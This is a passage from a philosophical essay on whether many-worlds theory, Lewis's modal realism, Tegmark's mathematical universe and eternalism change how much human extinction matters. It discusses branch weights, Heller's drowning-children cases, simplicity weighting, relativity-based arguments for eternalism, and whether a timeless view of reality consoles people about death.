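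The story suggests that people couldn't live in terror for decades, but it works less well as a guide to value, because it records only the attitudes of people in the tiny share of the weight that survives. People also get used to smoking and to living below volcanoes. The paper acknowledges that its characters may be biased towards expecting things to carry on as normal, but treats their attitude as a revealed preference.

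The physicists' conclusion is doubtful too. An agent who treats weights as probabilities would take twenty years of safety as overwhelming evidence that the theory about the reactors was wrong. Papineau similarly denies that survivors can cite their own survival as evidence for many worlds, because being the one who survives is no more likely on that theory than on any other. The paper replies that this presupposes a deeper fact about which successor is "me", which Carroll and many other supporters of many worlds reject. This dispute over what survivors should believe doesn't change how much weight the next disaster would remove.

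### Caution, growth and simulations

If weights play the role of probabilities, many-worlds theory should make little difference to practical decisions. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding (2018) tests this claim against two apparent exceptions.

The philosopher David Pearce thinks that we should drive "ultracautiously", because every careless trip injures someone in some branch. Vinding replies that we should aim to reduce expected suffering rather than minimise the number of branches in which we hurt anyone. Extreme caution also harms people. A rule that delayed all research on dangerous pathogens might prevent a laboratory escape in some branches but leave humanity without a vaccine in others, and the branches without a vaccine could have the greater weight. Vinding adds that an infinite universe would also contain every unlikely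 accident, so anyone who doesn't change how they drive because of distant duplicates has no reason to change it because of branches.

The other apparent exception is that value might grow explosively. The physicist Bryce DeWitt wrote of 10^100 copies of oneself constantly splitting into further copies. If each copy counted in full, the last moments before extinction would contain nearly all the value in history, and postponing the end by one second would be worth almost any sacrifice. Vinding follows Tegmark in denying that the number of distinguishable universes grows this way, and compares the branches to intertwined strands of rope that were there all along. A simpler answer, which doesn't depend on this picture, is to weight the value of each branch. When a branch of weight 1/6 splits, the resulting branches have a total weight of 1/6, so splitting alone adds no value.

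Vinding warns that his conclusion may reflect his wish to preserve common sense. The essay *ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* agrees that decisions shouldn't change, but suggests the theory could still affect how we think and feel about events in our lives.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) reaches a similar view when asking whether many-worlds theory makes advanced civilisations elsewhere more likely. The theory implies that some branches contain them, but if most of those branches have low weight, perhaps they should count for less in our decisions. The expected amount of such life may then be the same as in a single world.

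He does find one possible exception, in what we should believe about our own situation. Suppose a fair quantum coin determines whether someone builds a computer that simulates a thousand civilisations like ours. In a single world, we might think there is about a 50% chance that we are simulated, provided we don't treat our existence as evidence for a larger population. In many-worlds theory, the simulations certainly exist, in a branch with half the total weight. The thousand simulated civilisations have a combined weight of 500 and the original, which exists in both branches, has a weight of 1, so we should be more than 99% confident that we are simulated.

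Yet the weighted number of simulated civilisations is 500, the same as the expected number in a single world. Bostrom concludes that many-worlds theory may have no immediate practical implications for someone who evaluates the world impersonally. It could matter in practice to people whose values depend on what is true in their own branch, such as someone who wants to protect humanity only if the humans around her aren't simulated.

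## Modal realism and the mathematical universe

In many-worlds theory, every branch obeys the same laws and has a weight. According to modal realism and the mathematical universe hypothesis, everything possible exists, including universes with entirely different laws, and neither theory supplies weights. The philosopher David Lewis arrived at modal realism by asking what makes claims about possibility true, and Tegmark arrived at the mathematical universe hypothesis by asking what a complete physical theory would describe.

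### Lewis's worlds

Philosophers often take the claim that a nuclear war could have ended humanity in 1962 to mean that there is a possible world in which it did. *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds* (Bricker 2014) describes how possible worlds became a standard tool in logic, ethics, the philosophy of language and other fields in the later twentieth century. This raised the question of whether such worlds exist, and Lewis answered that they do. According to his modal realism, every way a world could be is a way some world is, and all these worlds exist as fully as ours. In some of them a nuclear war killed everyone in 1962, and the victims were real people.

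Lewis's worlds are not connected in space or time, and nothing that happens in one can cause anything in another. The word "actual" works like "here", so the inhabitants of each world are right to call their own world actual. Lewis also held that nobody exists in more than one world. Instead, you have counterparts in other worlds, who resemble you closely enough that what they do shows what you could have done. "You could have become a pilot" is true because one of your counterparts is a pilot.

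Lewis thought we should believe in these worlds because so much useful theory relies on them. Few philosophers have been convinced, and no observation could settle the matter, since the worlds are isolated from each other. Knutzen claims that every physically possible history occurs and compares this claim to modal realism, but his histories all belong to the actual world and obey its laws. His claim could also have been false, for instance if space were small, whereas modal realism is necessarily true if it is true.

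### Adams's objection and Lewis's replies

If modal realism is true, a pathogen kills everyone in some worlds and never escapes in others, and both kinds of world exist whatever we do. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Adams asked, "What is wrong with actualizing evils" if they will happen in some other world anyway? He thought our horror at deliberate evil showed that we regard the actual world as special in an absolute sense, but modal realism denies that it is.

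This problem is more basic than the one posed by infinite space. In an endless row of planets, the universe with Earth alive and the universe with Earth dead are two different possibilities, and we can compare them by adding up the differences planet by planet. Under modal realism, only one collection of worlds is possible. There is no second collection with one extinction fewer to compare it with, so there are no differences to add up. An agent whose only aim was to improve the whole collection could never have a reason to do anything.

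Lewis accepted this and denied that it matters, for two reasons. The first is that someone who wants to live wants to be living a certain kind of life themselves, not for that kind of life to occur somewhere among the worlds. *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism* (sordavie, 2004) quotes at length a passage in which Lewis called such wants egocentric and said that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to satisfy some condition, because the system could not have been otherwise. *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (Cresswell, 2005) gives the example of a lottery, where everyone who buys a ticket knows that somebody will win but wants to be the winner.

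Lewis's second reason is that the moral problem arises only for a very pure kind of utilitarian, one who wants to maximise the total good regardless of where it occurs or who enjoys it. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's remark that an ethics of our own world is "quite universalistic enough". Lewis thought of morality mainly in terms of virtue, honour, loyalty and affection, and on that view evils in other worlds have no bearing on what we should do.

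Nolan explains that Lewis used "egocentric" broadly, to cover concern for one's family, country or planet and its inhabitants. Wanting the eight billion people on Earth to survive the pathogen is egocentric in this sense. Nolan also reports that Lewis rejected consequentialism (the view that right and wrong depend on how good the results are) as an everyday ethics, but accepted it as a limiting case. Nolan takes this to mean that Lewis thought duty and honour less important than the possible destruction of thousands or millions of innocent lives. If so, Lewis would have counted consequences in a case of extinction, though only those in our own world.

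Cresswell finds the appeal to egocentric wants a strange defence of morality. He compares it to a common reply in discussions of poverty abroad, that we are responsible for our own. Many people reject that reply, and they may not see why concern should stop at the edge of our world if it doesn't stop at our country's border. An important difference is that aid can reach people in other countries, while nothing anyone does could help or harm people in other worlds.

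In a forum post, sordavie also objects that, on Lewis's view, our concern not to cause evil is a concern about other worlds after all. To know whether we would be causing a disaster, we must ask what would happen if we acted differently, and for Lewis that question is about nearby worlds. But we can use facts about other worlds to judge what our actions would cause without caring about what happens there, just as a cook can use reports from another kitchen to predict how a cake will turn out without caring whether anyone there enjoys it.

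Restricting ethics to our own world also doesn't solve the earlier problems. For Lewis, our world contains everything connected to us in space and time. If space is infinite, all our distant duplicates belong to our world, and we still need a rule for comparing infinite totals within it.

### Heller's drowning children

The philosopher Mark Heller revived Adams's objection in 2003 with a pair of cases, which Cresswell describes. In the first, only Roz can save a drowning child called Righty. Roz could easily do it, and she would clearly be wrong to walk past.

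In the second case, another child, Lefty, is drowning on a distant planet colonised by people from Earth, and only Lisa can save him. Roz and Lisa are in identical mental states, and each one's choice begins with the spin of an electron in her brain. By a law of nature, the two electrons must always have opposite spins. If Roz saves Righty, Lisa will let Lefty drown, and if Roz lets Righty drown, Lisa will save Lefty. Since one child lives and one dies either way, Heller thinks Roz may have no clear duty to save the child in front of her.

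Heller argues that if modal realism is true, we are always in Roz's second situation, because whenever we save a child, a counterpart lets one drown. Since we obviously should save drowning children, he concludes that modal realism is false. He thinks it doesn't matter that Roz doesn't cause Lisa's choice, because the other child will inevitably die if Roz acts.

Cresswell replies that Heller has described a strange fact about the actual world and mistaken it for modal realism. In Lewis's theory, "if I don't save the child, my counterpart will" means only "if I don't save the child, I still could have". That possibility is part of what makes the failure blameworthy, not an excuse for it, since nobody can blame you for not doing what you could not have done. Cresswell adds an account of duty, on which you should do something if one of the worlds open to you in which you do it is better than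 any in which you don't. We can rank these worlds without first deciding what worlds are. The best worlds open to us as the pathogen spreads are ones in which we develop a vaccine, so we should develop it.

This explains how a modal realist can talk about duty in the ordinary way, but it doesn't fully answer Heller's worry that the counterpart's child is a real child who really drowns. Translating her death into talk about what could have happened doesn't make it less real. Cresswell concedes that Lewis may find it hard to distinguish other worlds from disconnected parts of the actual one. If Lewis can't, Cresswell says, modal realism has already failed as an account of possibility, and the moral argument adds nothing to the case against it.

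In *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, Hill (2022) replies using Lewis's own decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor and two boxes, Lewis favored taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed and the extra box can only add to the total. Choosing whether to save a child looks similar if, as Heller assumes, one counterpart faces the same choice.

| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child drown |
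|---|---|---|
| You save the child | two saved | one saved, one drowned |
| You let the child drown | one saved, one drowned | two drowned |

Saving the child gives a better result in each column. Your saving her may be evidence that your counterpart does the opposite, but it doesn't cause your counterpart to do so. Anyone who takes both boxes should therefore save the child, and Hill concludes that the act does make a difference.

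A weakness of the table is that two of its four cells describe collections of worlds that could not exist, because modal realism implies that the collection could not have been different. In Newcomb's problem, every combination is possible because the predictor could in principle have filled the boxes differently. Hill responds by considering impossible worlds, in which the collection differs from the way it has to be, and asking which of them depart least from the truth. Your act could change your counterpart's behaviour only through a cause that crossed between isolated worlds or an unexplained necessary link between separate people, and Lewis rejected both. The nearest impossible world in which you act differently is therefore one where your counterpart behaves as before. This fits Lewis's other views, but most people are more confident that they should save a drowning child than they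 are about which impossible worlds are nearest.

Heller also artificially pairs each agent with a single opposite. You have infinitely many counterparts who save the child and infinitely many who don't, and a modal realist knows this before choosing. As in the example of Ayumi, your choice therefore gives you no evidence about what the others do, so even someone who follows evidential decision theory learns no bad news about other children by saving this one.

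A modal realist could also accept part of Heller's conclusion. When a teacher on a school trip says "everyone is on the bus", she is ignoring everyone who isn't on the trip, and what she says is true. Ordinary moral judgements may ignore other worlds in the same way. Letting the child drown is plainly wrong when we consider only the people we ordinarily have in mind, even if nothing could be better or worse from a standpoint that includes every world. The modal realist would still have to explain why the wider standpoint shouldn't take priority once we know that the other worlds are real.

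Miller (2006), in *Morality in a branching universe*, suggests that we have duties only to people who are real and causally connected to us. People in Lewis's other worlds are real but not causally connected to us. Lefty lives in the same universe as Roz, which may be why his fate seems to matter to her decision. The suggestion also explains why a collection of worlds that nobody can improve is a poor guide to action.

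Some people object to Heller's whole method. Vacchablogga's *Deriving an ‘is’ from an ‘ought’* (2024), a blog post, cites his argument as an example of the mistake of inferring what exists from what we should do. Miller describes a live controversy between those who reject metaphysical theories that conflict with firm moral beliefs and those who think such beliefs may need drastic revision. But one can accept Heller's method without accepting his conclusion. His argument needs two premises, that modal realism is true and that an act matters only if it changes the total over all worlds. Our certainty that the child should be saved shows that at least one is false. The second is much easier to give up, since few people have ever considered all possible worlds when thinking about right and wrong.

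### Tegmark's mathematical universe

Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis has similar implications for ethics but a different basis. His argument has four steps.

1. There is a reality that doesn't depend on human beings.
2. A complete description of it can't rely on concepts that make sense only to humans. It can mention only abstract items and the relations between them.
3. A collection of abstract items with relations between them is what mathematicians call a structure. The whole numbers together with the operation of addition are a simple example.
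4. If such a description leaves nothing out, our universe is the structure it describes.

Tegmark then asks why one mathematical structure should exist physically while others exist only mathematically. He sees no good answer and concludes that all of them exist physically. A structure as rich as ours has inhabitants who experience it as a physical world. The multiverses of infinite space and many-worlds theory may each fit within a single structure, so Tegmark's collection could include all the other multiverses.

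The fourth step is the most doubtful. A complete account of how things are related may still leave out what those things are, just as a full list of who is whose parent contains nothing else about the people on it. Even if our universe is a mathematical structure, the other structures might exist only in the sense that numbers do. Some physicists take the hypothesis seriously, but it is speculative and has no direct observational support.

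If the mathematical universe hypothesis is true, nothing can add to what exists or take anything away. The number 7 did not come into existence and can't be destroyed, and the same holds for every mathematical structure. Time is a feature inside some structures, so there is no outside time in which a structure could appear or vanish. If a pathogen killed everyone on Earth, the collection of structures would be the same as if everyone had lived.

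In a mathematical universe, what happens on Earth still depends on what people do there. The later parts of a structure with laws like ours depend on the earlier ones. If researchers develop a vaccine that prevents human extinction, humanity survives because of their work, even though the whole sequence is a timeless mathematical fact.

### Why counting fails again

An agent that cares about more than its own mathematical structure would need to know how much each structure counts. It can't count them all equally, because there are infinitely many. If each had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite, and if each had weight zero, the weights of separate structures would sum to zero. Physicists who study eternal inflation can at least apply a cutoff to one expanding spacetime and count what lies inside it, but Tegmark's structures don't share a spacetime, and no physical process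 produces them in any order.

Counting all mathematical structures equally also conflicts with experience. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no answers describe what happens in your room over the next second. The laws of physics might allow only one set of answers, but there are about 10^30 possible sets, and a mathematical structure exists for each. In nearly all of them, your surroundings become disordered. If all these structures counted equally, you should expect that to happen now. It doesn't, so anyone who believes in all the structures needs a reason to give orderly ones more weight.

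### Weighting by simplicity

The best-known proposal gives simple structures more weight. If the shortest complete description of a structure takes K bits, its weight is

2^-K.

Each additional bit of a description halves its weight. The weights add up to at most one if no description is the beginning of another. For example, the descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to one.

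Giving more weight to structures with shorter descriptions accounts for the order we observe. Laws take few bits to state compared with all the events they govern. A structure that follows our laws until noon and then departs from them needs a description of both the laws and the departure. If the departure takes 100 more bits, that structure has 2^-100, or about 10^-30, of the weight of the lawful one.

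Suppose, for example, that our structure takes only 10 bits to describe and contains eight inhabited planets, including Earth. Its weight is 2^-10, or 1/1,024. If the planets have equal shares, each has a weight of 1/8,192, or 2^-13, because picking out one planet from eight takes three more bits. The pathogen then removes a future with a weight of 1/8,192. Structures in which a sudden exception to the laws saves everyone also exist, but they have far less weight, and that weight is the same whether or not Earth survives here.

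A realistic universe might take a thousand bits or more to describe, which gives it a weight of about 10^-301 or less. Every other effect we have on Earth shrinks by the same factor, as it did on the average view in a vast finite universe, so the small weight doesn't make extinction trivial.

If the structure contains infinitely many planets, they can't all have equal shares, but their shares can depend on how many bits it takes to pick each one out. Under one standard code for whole numbers, the shares are as follows.

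| Planet | Bits needed | Share of the structure's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 each | 1/8 each |
| 4 to 7 | 5 each | 1/32 each |
| 1,000,000 | 39 | about 2 × 10^-12 |

The shares add up to one, so an infinite universe has a finite weighted value if there is a limit to how good or bad each planet's future can be. The loss of any planet reduces that value by a definite amount. This discount is much gentler than the earlier one, which halved the weight from each planet to the next. But both have the same fault, which is that a planet's importance depends on how someone numbered the planets.

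### Objections to simplicity weights

The number of bits a description takes depends on the programming language, and nothing in mathematics makes one language the correct one. Suppose our structure takes 500 bits in one language and a rival takes 510, so ours has 1,024 times the rival's weight. In another language, ours might take 520 bits and the rival 505, which would give the rival 32,768 times our weight.

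A theorem shows that the lengths any two general-purpose languages assign to the same structure differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a description in one language can begin with a program that translates the other. If the translator takes 100 bits, the weights can still differ by a factor of about 10^30. Scientists can tolerate this when they use such weights as starting probabilities, since enough evidence outweighs a bad starting point. An agent that uses them to value structures it will never observe can't correct its choice of language this way. It also can't calculate the weights exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every structure.

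If an act affects only people on Earth, the choice of language matters less than this suggests, because changing the structure's weight doesn't change how our options rank. It matters when an agent must trade off outcomes in one structure against outcomes in another, or when it compares its own comfort, counted at full value, with everyone else's weighted welfare.

The other main objection is that the weights may express a preference. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory, proposed that all possible worlds are real and that probabilities represent how much one cares about each of them. On this proposal, a world in which your chocolate bar turns into a hamster certainly exists, and you leave it out of your plans because you care very little about worlds that take so long to describe. Someone who cared mainly about complicated worlds would not be making a factual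 mistake, and neither would an agent that gave our structure almost no weight and let the pathogen spread.

People who think the weights are facts can point out that we find ourselves in a lawful world, which would be a remarkable coincidence if only our preferences favored such worlds. This argument supports giving simple structures more weight in our expectations, but it doesn't single out 2^-K, since a rule that divided the weight by three for each bit would also favor order. It also doesn't show that we should care about worlds in proportion to these weights. Under 2^-K, a world whose laws take 20 more bits to state than another's has about a millionth of the weight. It is hard to see why torture there should be a million times less bad when the victims suffer just as much. Branch weights raise a similar question, but they at least come from the physics of the theory and agree with measured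 frequencies.

### What an action can change

If everything possible exists, by choosing, an agent learns more about which world they are in but doesn't move to another one, since nobody changes places with a counterpart. Saying that an action changes which world the agent is in therefore has the same fault as Knutzen's term "self-locating". The idea does fit Lewis's account of wants, since a person who hopes to live through the pandemic hopes to be in a world where they do. But it gives no reason to act to someone who cares about all worlds equally, because the safe world and the doomed world both exist.

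A different answer is that an action changes how much weight goes to good outcomes. A structure's weight, 2^-K, depends only on its description, but what happens inside the structure depends partly on what people there decide. An agent can think of its decision as the output of a procedure that runs in many structures, as functional decision theory recommends. If the procedure produces the vaccine, all the planets where it runs survive, and their combined weight counts in favor of that decision.

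This gives definite numbers and a reason to act even to someone who cares about all the structures. But it needs the simplicity weights, which bring all their problems, and it has the same difficulty that Hill met. Once the laws of a structure are fixed, the output of a procedure inside it may be a mathematical fact. Asking what would have followed from a different output would then be like asking what would have followed if 7 had been even. Decision theorists have no agreed way to answer such questions.

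The third answer is that an action changes what happens to particular people. The eight billion people on Earth will live if somebody develops the vaccine and die if nobody does. This answer requires no weights and no links between decisions. It is especially clear in Lewis's theory, because each person exists in only one world and nobody elsewhere can live the rest of a victim's life for them. Accepting this answer means giving up the claim that saving these people improves the whole of reality, so an agent has to care about them for their own sakes, or at least about the world they live in.

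It works less well for people who haven't been born. McMahan thought merely possible people could lose out by never existing. Under modal realism, a merely possible person lives in another world and has their full life whatever we do, so our extinction deprives them of nothing. The loss of the future must then count as a loss to this world, which would have been better with more good lives in it. On the total view, applied to our own world, that loss is still 48 billion units.

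The conclusion about future people would be very different if possible futures were connected to us. Miller discusses the philosopher Storrs McCall's theory that the universe is a tree, with the past as its trunk and every physically possible future as a real branch growing from the present. As time passes, all the branches except one cease to exist. People who would be born in those futures are already real, and we can causally affect them, so Miller argues that by her test they matter morally. If failing to save a drowning child is wrong, then failing to have a child seems wrong too, since either way a real person ceases to exist. She treats this apparent duty to have children as a conflict between the theory and our moral intuitions.

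The theory implies that if the pathogen kills everyone, it eliminates all the future people on every branch where humanity would have survived. Most of them would have vanished anyway, because only one branch can remain, but if humanity had survived, the people on that branch would have lived.

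## The block universe and consolation about death

In McCall's branching universe, possible futures vanish as time passes but the past remains. Eternalism goes further and treats past, present and future things as equally real. On this view, reality is a four-dimensional block, with three dimensions of space and one of time. Cleopatra and the last human being both have places in it, just as Lima and Oslo have places on a map. The main rival view, presentism, holds that only present things are real, so Cleopatra is no longer real and the last human being isn't real yet.

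Philosophers have discussed the permanence of past lives mainly as a consolation for one person's death, so we need to know how well it consoles people in that case before applying it to the extinction of a whole species.

### The argument from relativity

Presentism is closer to common sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main motivation for eternalism comes from the theory of relativity, in which observers who move relative to each other can disagree about which distant events are happening now. If their relative speed v is far below the speed of light c, their judgements about events at a distance d differ by about

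v × d / c².

The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. At that distance, a relative speed of 120 metres per second, roughly half that of an airliner, makes a difference of one year to which events there count as present.

The physicist Wim Rietdijk and the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Nicholas Maxwell independently used this fact to argue for eternalism. Suppose the pathogen escapes today and the last person dies a year from now. An astronaut, Mira, is as far away as Andromeda and moving towards Earth at 120 metres per second.

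1. By our reckoning, a certain moment in Mira's life is happening now. If everything present is real, Mira at that moment is real for us.
2. By her reckoning at that moment, the last death on Earth is happening now, so it is real for her.
3. No observer is privileged, so whatever is real for someone who is real for us is also real for us.
4. The last death is therefore real for us, although it is a year in our future. Presentism says that it isn't, so presentism is false.

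Other observers, with suitable positions and speeds, give the same result for any event in our past or future. Putnam concluded that physics had solved the problem and left no philosophical questions about time.

*The Rietdijk–Putnam–Maxwell Argument*, a survey of the debate, discusses eleven objections. The most common one targets the argument's third step. If observers can disagree about what is happening now, perhaps they can also disagree about what is real. Relativity gives all observers the same laws, but it doesn't follow that they share a single reality. This reply implies that boarding a train would change which distant events are real for you. The philosopher Craig Callender calls the idea "more or less nonsense", while Lawrence Sklar sees no contradiction in it.

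Howard Stein objects to the first two steps. He argues that a "now" extending across the universe belongs to older physics, and that what we call the present in Andromeda depends on a choice of coordinates, which can't determine what is real there. He proved that relativity is compatible with another account, in which the events that have already happened, relative to you here and now, are those that could have affected you. A distant person could then become part of your past without ever having been part of your present. Putnam thought this absurd, but any account consistent with relativity requires some strange ways of speaking.

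Other critics point out that the argument relies on special relativity, which leaves out gravity. Models of an expanding universe with evenly spread matter divide naturally into moments of cosmic time, and a presentist could take one of those moments to be the present. Real matter is lumpy, so the division is only approximate. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics also seem to require a universal present, though no experiment could detect it.

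Putnam gave up the argument in 2008 because he had come to think the dispute was empty. Both sides agree that Cleopatra isn't real now but once was. Defenders of the debate answer that the two sides still disagree about how much there is, since a presentist's complete inventory of reality is only a small part of an eternalist's. *The Rietdijk–Putnam–Maxwell Argument* concludes that special relativity doesn't settle the matter without further philosophical assumptions. That seems right, although the survey also describes eternalism as the favoured view among philosophers of time. The consolation therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but it relies on a premise that physics hasn't established.

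### Einstein, Parfit and Le Poidevin

The best-known version of the consolation is in a letter that Albert Einstein wrote shortly after the death of his friend Michele Besso. Einstein wrote that Besso had left this peculiar world a little before him, but that this meant nothing. For physicists like them, he added, the division between past, present and future was only a "stubbornly persistent illusion".

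When the novelist Joyce Carol Oates's husband, Raymond Smith, died, Parfit offered her a similar thought. He told her that after the death of someone he loved, it had helped him to remember that this person "was not less real because she wasn't real now". He added that people in New Zealand aren't less real because they aren't here.

The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin developed the idea into an argument addressed to atheists who don't expect an afterlife. If the passage of time is an illusion, he wrote, then the things we value are "eternally real", and death is only one of the limits of a life in time. He thought this gives atheists a reason to fear death less.

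Le Poidevin relies on the B-theory of time, which adds to eternalism the claim that no moment is objectively the present. Events come before or after one another, and those relations never change. "The pandemic is over" is true when someone says it after the pandemic, just as "it's raining here" is true when someone says it where it's raining.

### What "eternally real" could mean

Mikel Burley has raised two objections to Le Poidevin. The first is that "eternally real" has two possible meanings, and neither supports the consolation. It could mean that a person exists at every time, including after their death, which is false on any ordinary understanding of existence. Or it could mean that it will always be true that the person lived. Burley accepts this claim, but a presentist can accept it too, so it isn't a special benefit of the B-theory. He also denies that it gives anyone a reason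 not to fear death.

Sider explains in *The Evil of Death* why the first meaning is tempting. An eternalist describing all of reality will say that Socrates exists, because the description includes things at all times. In everyday speech, though, "Socrates exists" means that he still exists, and eternalists deny this as firmly as everyone else. Socrates is located in the block, but not in the present century. Anyone who takes "the dead exist" to mean that they are still around has confused the two uses of "exist".

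Burley's second objection is about how emotions depend on beliefs about time. The philosopher Arthur Prior had pointed out that people say "thank goodness that's over" after something painful, such as a visit to the dentist. If all times are equally real, it is hard to see what they are thankful for. They can't be thankful that the visit ends at noon, since that was already true in the morning. Most B-theorists reply that relief is directed at what the person believes, which is that the pain is past. The belief is true because the pain comes before the relief, and the relief is reasonable if the person has good grounds for the belief.

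Burley applies the same account to an atheist called Jo, who fears death because she believes she will no longer exist afterwards. Her belief is true if there is no time after her death at which she can be found. B-theorists who reject an afterlife agree there is no such time, so Jo's fear is as reasonable as it was before she heard about the B-theory. If her fear were a mistake, relief after leaving the dentist would seem to be a mistake too.

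Deng, in *On whether B-theoretic atheists should fear death*, partly defends Le Poidevin. She argues that Burley is wrong to treat Jo's views about time as irrelevant. If the B-theory did give Jo some kind of existence beyond her lifespan, her belief that death would be the end of her could be false, and a fear based on that belief would be unreasonable. But it is hard to say what kind of existence this would be. A very minimal kind wouldn't comfort Jo, and if she were alive at all times, her headaches would last for ever too.

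Deng looks for something in between, and suggests that all the moments of ordinary time may exist together in a second realm, which has only a single, eternal present. Jo would still die in ordinary time, but her whole life would also be permanently present in the second realm. Deng thinks this could comfort someone who believed it, since people generally find it easier to know that a friend is far away than that the friend is in the past. She admits that the view is strange, and that it is unclear why the second realm deserves to be called temporal or how it relates to ordinary time. Even if the second realm exists, she writes, it can't remove the fear of no longer existing, and it helps even less with sadness over other people's deaths.

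Deng also has to explain why headaches don't become more troubling if they too are permanently present. She answers that nobody would care about a past headache in the second realm, although people might well care that their friends were there. This is plausible for headaches but not for torture. If it is good news that a friend's happiest day is permanently present, it is bad news that a torture victim's worst day is too. Deng acknowledges that the realm would contain real horrors, and suggests only that it might be comforting despite them.

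Some philosophers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same picture of time. Death seems bad because it deprives people of further good life, but it can seem puzzling how someone who no longer exists could be deprived of anything. Harry Silverstein answers that the dead are as real as distant planets, so there is someone to bear the loss. For him, eternalism helps explain why death is an evil.

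Sider thinks we can't decide between these reactions by metaphysics alone. Discovering the correct quantum theory of the human body wouldn't change how people feel about those they love, but a child who discovers what meat is may never want to eat it again. There is no general rule for determining which kind of discovery eternalism would be. Sider also thinks we can explain why death is bad without choosing a theory of time. On Fred Feldman's account, a death is bad for someone if their life as a whole would have been better without it. Presentists and eternalists can both say that Princess Diana's early death was bad for her because her life would otherwise have been better overall.

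### Consolation and grief

Parfit was writing to a widow, and grief raises its own problems, which Dominic Wilkinson (2023) examines in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*. (He is a medical ethicist, not the Hayden Wilkinson who wrote about infinite worlds.) He separates the claim that philosophy makes it rational to care less about death from the claim that it actually leads people to care less, and either could be true without the other.

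Parfit had two grounds for consolation about death. One was his view of personal identity, on which there is no deep, lasting self and a person's connection to their future is only a matter of degree. The other was an attitude to time, which he illustrated with an imagined man called Timeless, who cares as much about past pleasures and pains as about future ones. As death approaches, Timeless has less to look forward to but correspondingly more to look back on, which he enjoys just as much.

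Wilkinson doubts that many people could become like Timeless. Our preference for having pain behind us and pleasure ahead of us is deeply ingrained, and some philosophers question whether a person without it would be recognisably human. Losing it might also be harmful. Samuel Scheffler asks why someone who could get as much from remembering an evening with friends as from having another would bother to arrange one, and what this would do to friendship.

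Even Timeless would have something to grieve over. Wilkinson points out that the bereaved grieve for the relationship they have lost, and not only for what the dead person has missed. That is why people grieve deeply for someone who died at the end of a long life, or who was suffering and wanted to die. A widow can't hold her husband or ask his advice, however real he is in 1990. Parfit's comparison with New Zealand also leaves out that people there can write back. Wilkinson suggests that the dead are more like passengers on a space probe that has passed out of radio contact and gets further away each day.

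Wilkinson finds that more powerful consolations for grief have greater drawbacks. One that made the loss seem small would probably work by weakening the mourner's attachment to the person who died, and most people wouldn't want to love their families less to miss them less. Such a consolation is also hard to offer to others. Oates understood that Parfit's letter was sincere, but wrote that some people would find it "unfeeling, heartless & even tactless".

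### Does belief lower the fear of death?

Parfit reported that his view of the self made death seem less bad to him. To check whether such beliefs have this effect more widely, Wilkinson turns to *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018). Tibetan Buddhism teaches that no self persists from one moment to the next, and that understanding this reduces the fear of death. The researchers therefore compared Tibetan monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus and Americans.

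The researchers first asked 520 people how connected they felt to their future selves, and how strongly they agreed that a core self stays the same throughout life. Nearly 1,600 people then completed a 31-item scale on what frightened them about dying within a year. Four items measured fear of self-annihilation, the fear that Buddhist teaching is especially meant to relieve.

Finally, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and owned the only dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same illness, and the researchers varied how much extra life the stranger would gain. The last column of the table gives the share who would keep the medicine even if the stranger would gain more than five years.

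| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1–7) | Would always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastic Tibetans | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| American Christians | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
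| Non-religious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics rejected a lasting self more strongly than any other group, and 95% of them said this belief helped them cope with death. Yet they feared self-annihilation far more than anyone else and were the least willing to give up the medicine. When the researchers asked thirty Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist would answer, the average fear rating was only 2.23. On the death scale as a whole, the monastics were about as fearful as most of the other groups.

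Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics hold the doctrine sincerely but still feel that the past they remember and the future they imagine are their own. None of the participants were long-term meditators, and Buddhist writers say that it takes prolonged meditation to get rid of this feeling. The monastics may also have been more honest than the others, or have thought about death more often.

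The study compares groups that differ in many ways besides their beliefs, so it can't show that denying the self causes fear. Results from the other groups don't suggest much of an effect in either direction. Lay Tibetans believed in a core self much less than Americans did, but the two groups feared self-annihilation about equally.

The study is only indirect evidence about the block universe, because it measured beliefs about the self, and a person can believe in a lasting self while accepting eternalism. Wilkinson knows of no similar research on whether a more timeless attitude reduces the fear of death. The study does show that people can sincerely rely on a metaphysical belief for comfort and still be very afraid, so we can infer little from the reports of Einstein and Parfit about how eternalism would affect others.

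### From one death to an extinction

Suppose the consolation works for an individual death. To see whether it extends to extinction, we can compare two complete human histories. In the first, the pathogen kills everyone and about 10^11 people ever live. In the second, somebody stops it and 10^13 people ever live. If eternalism is true, everything in the actual history is equally real, whichever of the two it is.

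But the two blocks don't contain equal amounts of welfare, even though they are equally real. If the average welfare in both is 6, the first contains 6 × 10^11 units and the second 6 × 10^13. On the total view, the first is worse by 5.94 × 10^13 units. Adopting eternalism doesn't change this calculation, because the total view in its usual form already counts everyone who ever lives, past, present or future.

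Someone might object that the calculation leaves out the special value of being permanently real. If permanence makes every unit of welfare worth 50% more, the first block is worth 9 × 10^11 and the second 9 × 10^13, and the gap between them grows to 8.91 × 10^13. Anyone who thinks permanence makes a good life more valuable should therefore regard the loss of 9.9 × 10^12 good lives as larger than it first appeared.

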